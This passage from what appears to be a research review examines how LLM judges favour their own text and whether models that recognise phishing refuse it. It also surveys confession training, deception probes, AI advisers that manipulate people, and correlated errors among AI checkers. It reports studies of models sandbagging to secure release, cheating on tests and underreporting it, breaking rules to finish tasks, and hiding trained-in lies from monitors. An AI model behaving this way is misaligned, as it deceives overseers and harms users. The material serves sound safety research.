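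This seems to contradict the finding that larger models are less biased. Both results can be true if very small models look biased mostly because they judge badly, and competent judges don't become fairer as they improve.

Apparent self-preference may also be a preference for machine writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), models rewrote human résumés and then judged the results. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own résumés to those from other models. DeepSeek-V3 did, and it strongly favored its own over Llama's.

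### Recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes?

The bias that remains after these controls could have more than one cause. The *recognition* explanation is that the judge prefers a text because it identifies the text as its own. The *familiarity* explanation is that the judge prefers text with low perplexity, which its own text often has. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes this as judges equating the quality of a text with how likely they find its words. Such a judge would also favor similar text by other writers.

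A third possibility is that the judge repeats a mistake it made as a writer. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a wrong solution, then misread the problem again when checking it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges' preferences for their own answers were often justified, and that unjustified preferences persisted especially when the judge had done the task badly.

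Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that leave no room for taste. For one benchmark, the judges decided whether an answer followed instructions such as "no commas". For another, they decided whether a program would pass a given test. A computer could check the correct verdicts. The researchers looked only at failures and calculated

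ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table also includes HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations whose criteria are partly subjective. Its reference verdicts came from a panel of five models.

| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
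| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is less alarming than it seems. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the code tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failures. When that rate is so low, even a moderate error rate on its own failures produces a large ratio. For example, a judge that passed 2% of other models' failures and 40% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

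GPT-5's failures may also be harder for any judge to spot than those of weaker models. The ratio alone doesn't correct for this, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and judge quality.

The difference between the first two columns fits the shared-mistakes explanation well. In the full study, the ratio was reliably above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges on code, which takes understanding that the writer could have lacked, but for only 2 on comma counting, which doesn't. Recognition may still play a part, since Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference is related to how well judges identify their own text.

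Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 out of 200 ready-made story elements, such as a setting or an event. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made them. Although the models had written none of the text, a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

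Before any adjustment, several judges seemed to favor their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most other judges also liked Kimi's selections. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. The effect was also not significant when they kept all ten judges and let the degree of self-preference vary between judges.

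In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and the statement was true only half the time. Before adding the labels, they had matched the judges' own selections with others that the judges had rated about equally. These are the average ratings:

| Who made the selection | Labeled "your own" | Labeled as another model's |
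|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by more than 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and lower scores to the rest, than they gave without labels. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was.

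Chae and colleagues consider this evidence against familiarity, because judges didn't favor their own selections, which should be the most familiar to them. Familiarity can't explain the label effect, since the same selection got different scores under different labels. But the first experiment is weak evidence about the effect of low perplexity in ordinary text, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences. A judge may still favor its own phrasing even if it doesn't favor its own choice of plot elements.

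The label effect shows how judges react when told who wrote a text, so it also doesn't show that recognition normally causes self-preference. Judges would react this way to their own unlabeled text only if they could recognize it, and most evidence suggests that they recognize it weakly. Panickssery and colleagues had also swapped authors' names on summaries in 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored whichever summary carried their own name, but only in one of two news collections.

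The effect can also change direction depending on the quality being rated. When Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with research proposals, the "your own" label raised novelty ratings by 0.24 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues did this with résumés, and also tried a majority vote that included smaller models. These measures reduced the preference for a model's own résumés over human ones by 17% to 63%. But in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a reminder about self-preference corrected none of Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified votes for its own news summaries.

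The same researchers then tried steering, which means changing the model's internal activity while it judged. They calculated how its activity differed between biased and unbiased verdicts, and adjusted it in the unbiased direction. This reversed 97% of the unjustified votes for its own summaries. But when the model wasn't told who wrote each summary, steering also reversed 87% of the justified ones. It had mostly made the model vote against itself, much as a suspicious prompt makes an email filter block legitimate mail along with phishing. A second way of calculating the adjustment reversed 47% of the justified votes, but also half of the correct votes for the other model's summary.

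Rewriting the text can also reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, which reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. This result is consistent with both recognition and familiarity, since rewriting removes clues to authorship and familiar phrasing. Rewriting is risky for a manipulation detector, though, because it could remove the false urgency or veiled threat that the detector is supposed to find.

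Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average without changing the text.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The evidence is less clear on whether letting a judge reason at length helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it did, while *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found only limited evidence for this after controlling for uncertainty. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference when judges checked whether answers followed instructions.

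### What carries over to manipulation

A model that prefers its own writing may still recognize when that writing is manipulative. It may rate its own scam email as clear and persuasive when asked about quality, then flag the email for those same traits when asked about harm. An 8-point bias in quality ratings therefore can't be used to calculate how many scams a model would miss.

The usual experiments also differ from screening because they often ask a judge which of two texts is better, while an email filter evaluates one message at a time. St. Amand and colleagues found weaker recognition for single texts, and Pombal and colleagues found much weaker self-preference when judges checked separate criteria than when they compared two answers.

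The medical conversations come closest to a test for manipulation. Some of their criteria describe faults, and an answer that meets one loses points. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on these criteria than on those describing merits. A criterion for manipulation, such as "Does this reply use the customer's money worries as pressure?", would also describe a fault. But it is still a guess that a judge would overlook such pressure in its own replies, and two of the six judges in the table were stricter with their own medical answers than with those of unrelated models.

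If shared mistakes are an important cause, leniency should depend on how the manipulation came about. A model instructed to manipulate is told which tactic to use, so it need not be bad at recognizing that tactic. A model that pressures a customer without such an instruction may have failed to notice anything wrong with what it wrote, and a copy of it could easily make the same mistake when checking the text. Experiments that instruct models to write manipulative or persuasive texts would miss leniency toward uninstructed manipulation. This limitation applies to the comparison of four models' persuasive rewrites, which showed no appreciable own-output effect.

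Labels could matter in systems where a model reviews its own drafts, because the instructions often say whose draft it is. A judge that gives higher marks to text labeled as its own might also rate that text as less manipulative. It could equally become stricter, as the judges did when rating the feasibility of research proposals. If a different model checked the drafts, they could not accurately be labeled as the checker's own, but any weakness that both models share would remain.

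None of these self-preference studies tests whether a model is more lenient toward its own manipulative text. Adapting the label experiment to test this would be fairly easy. Several models would each write manipulative and harmless messages, some when instructed to and some while pursuing an ordinary sales goal. Every model would then estimate the chance that each message is manipulative, with the message labeled as its own, as another model's, or not at all.

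## Does a model that recognizes manipulation refuse to write it or admit to it?

A model can have an enforcement gap, meaning that it recognizes a request as harmful but complies anyway. For example, it may label a request for a scam as harmful when asked to classify it, but still write the scam. Much of the concern about AI-written manipulation is that models may fail to recognize it, but better detection would not by itself make a model with an enforcement gap refuse.

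### Phishing requests that models flag and fulfill

For *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) collected 70,015 requests. About half were harmless, and the rest asked for phishing websites, emails, text messages or phone scripts. Five open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, classified every request. The researchers then gave 800 phishing requests to these five models and three others, and counted how often a model produced something an attacker could use.

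The paper's headline figures are detection rates of up to 96% and attack success of up to 98.5% for phone scripts. These figures come from different models. The 98.5% belongs to Vicuna 13B, which classified nothing. The five models that did both tasks allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Phishing requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Phishing requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 99% | 21% | 86% |
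| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 6% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99% | 6% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 26% | 15% |

The last column averages the four kinds of phishing. These separate rates don't show how often a model flagged and fulfilled the same request, but they set a minimum. Phi-3 flagged 99.2% of the phishing requests and fulfilled 86.1%. If the 800 requests are typical of the rest, the overlap is at least

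99.2% + 86.1% − 100% = 85.3%

The same calculation gives at least 50% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. All five models recognized nearly all of the phishing requests, so differences in recognition can't explain why Phi-3 fulfilled almost six times as many as Llama did.

### Did the models know what they were writing?

The detection rates are probably too high, because the five models being tested also determined the correct answers by majority vote. If three of them overlooked a phishing request, it counted as harmless, and the two that caught it were counted as wrong. Human experts decided 2,889 cases in which the models reached no consensus, though the paper doesn't explain how five yes-or-no votes can fail to produce a majority. Using the models' own votes as the answer key matters less for requests that openly ask for phishing, which few models would misread.

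A bigger problem is that only the classification task came with a long definition of phishing and instructions to flag anything the models were unsure about. When asked to write, a model may therefore have complied because it never considered whether the request was harmful, rather than because it noticed the harm and went ahead. Asking for a verdict and then for the text in the same conversation would help separate these explanations.

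The study also tests whether models recognize requests for phishing emails, rather than the finished emails. A request often states the purpose that the email hides, so a model could flag every request and still fail to recognize the emails it wrote in response.

Mishra and colleagues trained small classifiers to screen requests before they reach the model, and the best was 98.27% accurate. These classifiers learned from the same labels, so they may repeat the five models' mistakes. The models' own verdicts could also serve as a filter. Blocking whatever Gemma flagged would have stopped about 99% of the phishing requests, along with 5% of the harmless ones.

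### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Studies of what happens inside models suggest how recognition and refusal can come apart. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

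Adding this direction to the activations makes the model treat a harmless request more like a harmful one. A refusal direction comes from a similar comparison, and adding it makes the model more likely to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as two different directions in their activations. At the last token of a request, the activations for harmful requests the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole input, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The first position seems to reflect whether the model represents the request as harmful, and the second whether it will refuse.

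To test this, the researchers asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. The models were told to answer "Certainly" if so, a word that a general push toward refusing would not produce. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though it made the models refuse when they were asked to carry out such requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness.

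Models can also recognize harm too late. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when models missed the harm in a disguised request, they still registered it internally while writing the answer, but carried on. When the researchers trained two small models to link the two directions, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often. Training can therefore reduce the enforcement gap, at least in part.

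Both studies concern harmful requests in general. A request for a pushy sales pitch may produce a much weaker signal of harmfulness than a request for help with a crime, so the model may be less likely to recognize the harm and refuse.

Agents working on longer tasks provide clearer evidence that a model can have the relevant fact in its context and still act against it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked an approval. The models broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it was in an internal document and the instructions urged them to finish. When the user had stated the same rule, they broke it in 8.5% of runs.

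Failure to notice the rule can't explain most of these violations. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of rules from documents, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The sample included only tasks on which the same model had obeyed the rule when there was no pressure to finish, so the share could differ for other violations. Violation rates also varied widely between models. When the rule was in a document and there was pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%.

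### Training models to confess

A model that doesn't refuse might at least admit afterwards what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to do this, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

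*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess should favor the truth even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution works 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. Training then rewards the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But an admission is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the trick. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time, training favors honesty.

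An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put the required number in parentheses after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the grader often accepted the number as correct. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

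Across tests designed to induce misbehavior, OpenAI reports an average 4.4% chance that the model misbehaved and didn't confess. It would be easy to misread this as the share of misconduct that goes unadmitted, but it is a share of all answers. The share of misconduct that goes unadmitted is

4.4% ÷ share of answers that contain misconduct

The 4.4% figure alone doesn't show how much of its misconduct the model admits, because that depends on how many answers contained misconduct. If half of them did, the model failed to admit about 9% of it, compared with 44% if only a tenth did.

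OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty but less so about manipulation, because a model that doesn't recognize pressure in its own reply can't confess to it. The tests also gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but no particular reason to hide this afterwards, so they provide little evidence about a model that would benefit from hiding it.

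A model can also confess to what it did without saying why. Barak and colleagues found that a later training run generally made the model more likely to admit misbehavior, but its confessions appeared to get worse on tests of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so because a high score would have prevented its release. Similarly, a company's chatbot could admit that it recommended a voucher but not mention that the company had told it to.

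Agents are less open in their ordinary reports when they have cheated. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44 model versions worked on tasks whose instructions conflicted with the tests used to check the work. Agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of final reports when they hadn't cheated and about 51% when they had. An agent could mention the conflict without admitting that it had exploited the test, so the share of cheating agents that confessed may be lower than 51%.

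### Asking models what they meant, or what they would do

Models are also unreliable when asked whether they intended an output. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) made ten open models begin their answers to harmful requests with chosen words, let the models write the rest, and then asked them whether they had intended the answer. When the forced opening had changed whether a model refused, the models still claimed they had intended the answer 25.3% of the time on average.

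Qwen3-14B distinguished the two situations best, claiming about 87% of its normal answers and 13% of the forced ones. But when asked whether anyone had tampered with its answer, it almost always answered no in both situations. A small change in the question can therefore affect how accurate such self-reports are.

Self-recognition would not solve this problem, because the model did write most of the forced answer. The models seem to have judged whether the answer was something they would normally say. When they disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety, and removing the refusal direction erased nearly all of the difference between normal and forced answers. Removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, so refusal may not fully explain it. If the models do judge answers this way, they would probably be worse at disowning manipulation that looks harmless.

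Asking a model in advance whether it would misbehave is hardly more informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how often they would do things like lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine tests, the average correlation between the models' predictions and their behavior was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

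Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking them the same thing about AI agents in general gave 0.28, so they were probably using general knowledge about AI rather than knowledge of themselves. They also predicted harmful behavior from themselves an average of 15 percentage points less often than from other agents. A chatbot's assurance that it would never exploit a worried customer is therefore very weak evidence that it wouldn't.

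### Lies that show only in the activations

A model may deny a lie while its activations still contain signs of it. Researchers can look for these signs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. They train the weights on examples labeled honest or deceptive, so that a high total indicates deception.

Such a probe is useful only if it detects lies unlike those it was trained on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this. The researchers first instructed models to lie about facts the models knew, then fine-tuned 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One treated every user as a woman, used feminine forms when translating their sentences into French, and denied knowing their gender. Its written reasoning referred to the user's gender,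 which is evidence that it was lying, not mistaken.

The table gives median scores for two probes, one applied to the model's answer and the other to its reply when asked whether it lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies identified as lies and the share of honest answers identified as honest, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
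|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer | 85% | 52% | 75% |
| Reads the reply about lying | 81% | 65% | 75% |

The first probe's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but it still usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Much of the drop therefore comes from a threshold that no longer suited the texts. A threshold problem had also inflated an earlier result. In 2025, researchers reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

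The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed ordinary models to keep the secret about gender, without fine-tuning them, the first probe did badly again, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie. The second had a balanced accuracy of 85%, so its earlier failure probably came from the fine-tuning. On lies that models had been trained to tell, a language model that read their written reasoning did better than either probe, at 82%. But the researchers had trained those models on examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the lies easier to detect from the reasoning.

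In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) got much better results on seven kinds of hidden behavior from the same study. They also trained an eighth model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so. They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. Their most complex probe, which reads activations from several layers and many tokens at once, had an AUROC above 90% for five of the eight models, but only 63% for one that pretended to be bad at math. So poor transfer is not inevitable, but the probes and the training data both changed, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

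The model with the fictional cloud provider is the closest of these to a manipulative sales assistant. The probe detected 94% of its false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When the same model talked to users of a free version, it had no sales goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The probe was evidently responding to more than the words of the denial, which could be the same in both cases.

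A probe may not be necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the complex probe. These probabilities can therefore reveal a lie even when the model would deny it, though only to a developer who can see them and not to a customer reading the reply.

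These probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not true statements that mislead. An assistant that uses a customer's money worries to sell something may not say anything false.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception research uses models instructed to deceive, but a deployed model may deceive without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares both kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to invent something or leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it did.

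The directions for the two kinds of deception partly overlapped. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions. Probes also transferred better one way than the other:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 98% |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 89% |
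| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 93% |

Training on instructed deception lowered the probe's score by only about four points when it just had to classify answers as honest or deceptive. The drop was much larger when it also had to name the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labeled 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the spontaneous omissions. It recognized over 99% of the honest answers, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would have seen no problem.

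Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them can easily find more obvious ones. The spontaneous examples also had noisier labels, which may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. The study covers only one model and uses scenarios that another model wrote, and few of the spontaneous responses contained fabrications.

Spontaneous deception was also hard to detect before the model began its answer. Just before that point, a probe trained on spontaneous examples had a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing, compared with 93% when applied to the answer's tokens. At least in this model, a probe would have to check for spontaneous deception during or after the answer.

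## Can AI checkers oversee manipulation written by AI?

An AI checker reads another model's writing and, if it detects manipulation, blocks the text or warns the recipient. How good a checker needs to be depends partly on how well people protect themselves without one. In experiments, many people followed manipulative advice and still found the adviser helpful.

### What people notice on their own

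In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. The decisions were financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to deal with a conflict. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. Neutral advisers tried to serve the user. Manipulative advisers had a hidden objective that favored a harmful option, and some also had a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. In each cell, the first figure is for financial decisions and the second is for emotional ones.

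| Adviser | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | People who found the adviser helpful | People who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% / 13% | 98% / 87% | 0% / 3% |
| Hidden objective | 61% / 42% | 87% / 86% | 13% / 8% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 60% / 42% | 79% / 76% | 29% / 10% |

The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for neutral financial advice, so the effect there may be smaller than the table suggests, though it is still large. At least three quarters of the people with a manipulative adviser found it helpful, so a company that judged its assistant by customer ratings would have little reason to suspect a problem.

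The last column probably understates how many people noticed something, because nobody asked them about hidden motives. The tactics seem to have made the adviser easier to see through without making it more effective. But the difference in the financial group could be chance, since the percentages suggest it was 11 of 38 people against 5 of 38. The participants also had nothing to lose, so they may have followed the advice more readily than they would have with their own money.

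Akbulut and colleagues made the decisions more realistic by letting people give up part of their bonus payment. Participants in the UK, the US and India discussed a policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. A control group read cards that also favored one side. The model influenced people most on investments, where it changed their opinions and how much of a bonus they invested. On policy, it changed people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition, but not their donations. It had the least influence on supplements, and when it had only a hidden goal, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

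Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its assistant on American investors may therefore learn little about how the assistant influences patients in India. These figures include honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so they don't show how much harm a checker could prevent.

People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. This doesn't show that fear and guilt backfired, because the model may have turned to them when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such links without correcting for multiple comparisons. But if the pattern is real, a checker that catches mostly fear and guilt would remove manipulation that wasn't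 working well anyway.

### Do AI warnings help?

*SCRIPTMIND* tested whether AI help makes people more suspicious during a scam. Ninety-eight people listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor and rated their suspicion at each of five stages. One group had no help, another got a single AI warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got help at every stage from a model that predicted what the scammer would say next.

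| Stage of the call | No help | One warning | Help at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller says the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed reliably only at the last two stages, when people who got either kind of help were more suspicious. Those who got a single warning were almost as suspicious as those who got constant help, and the small differences between them are well within the noise. The experiment suggests that AI help can make people more suspicious, but not that a running explanation works better than one well-timed warning.

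The researchers told all participants that the caller might be a scammer, so even the group without help was on its guard. A warning might do more for someone who suspects nothing, or it might do less, because a real victim may be frightened and a real scammer can explain the warning away. The experiment measured suspicion rather than whether people would hang up. It also used only a scam call, so it can't show whether the same help would make people distrust a real prosecutor.

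The detection results in the same study suggest that this could be a serious problem. The study reports false positives as a share of all test conversations, half of which came from legitimate police calls, so the rates given here are double the published figures. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of the legitimate conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 66%, while all three missed almost no scams. Someone who got a warning during two out of three legitimate police calls would soon learn to ignore it. The best fine-tuned model wrongly flagged only about 2%, but it had trained on the same kinds of scams and legitimate calls. The three commercial models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

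### Choosing a checker

A company can most easily check a model's text with another copy of the same model, since it already runs that model. The comparison of four models' persuasive rewrites gave little reason to think a copy is especially bad at recognizing manipulation in its own model's writing. But a copy could still miss manipulation that the model wrote without being told to, and self-preference could make it more lenient.

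A model from another company avoids this problem only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most with ten choices, 349 models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. After accounting for accuracy and other traits, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first comparison and seven in the second.

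Random guessing is a rather low standard here, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who studied separately would fall for the same trick answer. But the reason two checkers make the same mistake matters little for oversight, since the second fails to correct the first either way.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that shared mistakes also distort judging. Nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that would give the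 same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right, even if it doesn't recognize or favor related models. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Most of this evidence comes from questions of fact and reasoning, and two models that share a mistaken belief about chemistry won't necessarily miss the same guilt trip. But if shared training data and methods produce similar mistakes on such different subjects, it would be optimistic to assume manipulation is an exception.

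A trained detector is more likely to make different mistakes, because it learns from labeled examples of what it is looking for. In the customer-service experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the replies that were hardest for every zero-shot judge were the easiest for the best trained detector, so using the two kinds of checker together is promising. The trained detector did worse on vulnerabilities missing from its training, and a general model may be a useful backup there. How much they would catch together depends on how many manipulative replies both miss.

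### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of manipulative texts. We can multiply these rates to find that 4% get past both only if the misses are independent, meaning that when one checker misses a text, the other is no more or less likely to miss it.

Let p be the share of texts that each checker misses, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same texts. For two events that each have probability p, correlation is defined as

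r = (share missed by both − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the share that both miss gives

share missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of manipulative texts get past both checkers. Adding the second checker still reduces the misses from 20% to 12%, but it would reduce them to 4% if the two checkers' misses were independent.

False alarms also depend on how the checkers' verdicts are combined. Suppose each checker also flags 10% of harmless texts by mistake, and these mistakes are correlated to the same degree.

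| Rule | Manipulation missed, independent | Harmless texts flagged, independent | Manipulation missed, r = 0.5 | Harmless texts flagged, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Flag if either checker flags | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both flag | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |

If a flag from either checker is enough, the pair misses less manipulation than one checker alone but raises more false alarms. Requiring both to flag the content reduces false alarms but misses more. Shared mistakes weaken both rules. For example, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to a tenth if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but only roughly in half if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The larger reduction would be a great help in screening email, where even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

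An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. If these correlations also held for missed manipulation, and each checker missed 20% of it, two frontier models would both miss 13%, while a frontier model and a small open model would both miss 5%.

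A small open model isn't automatically the better second checker, because it will usually miss more than 20% of manipulative texts. If the frontier model misses 20% and the small model misses 40%, then 8% get past both, even if their misses are independent. That is better than 13%, but the small model probably also raises more false alarms.

For larger groups of judges, researchers estimate how many independent judges would give as much information:

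effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier models in the study by Hossain and colleagues are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding judges could never raise the effective number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The effective number measures how much averaging the votes reduces random error, but it doesn't directly measure how often the majority will be right.

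Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time instead of 90.0%, and 71.3% instead of 67.3% on a second dataset, built for training safer models. So adding weaker judges can improve the vote. But on the first dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right 93.3% of the time, and diversity didn't make up for the weaker judges' mistakes.

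Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. Together, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. The majority vote was slightly more accurate than the best single model on one set of questions (72.0% vs. 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% vs. 84.2%). When all nine models agreed on a question from the first set, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

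Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority choice of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the models' shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable minority opinions, and labels for manipulation have the same problem.

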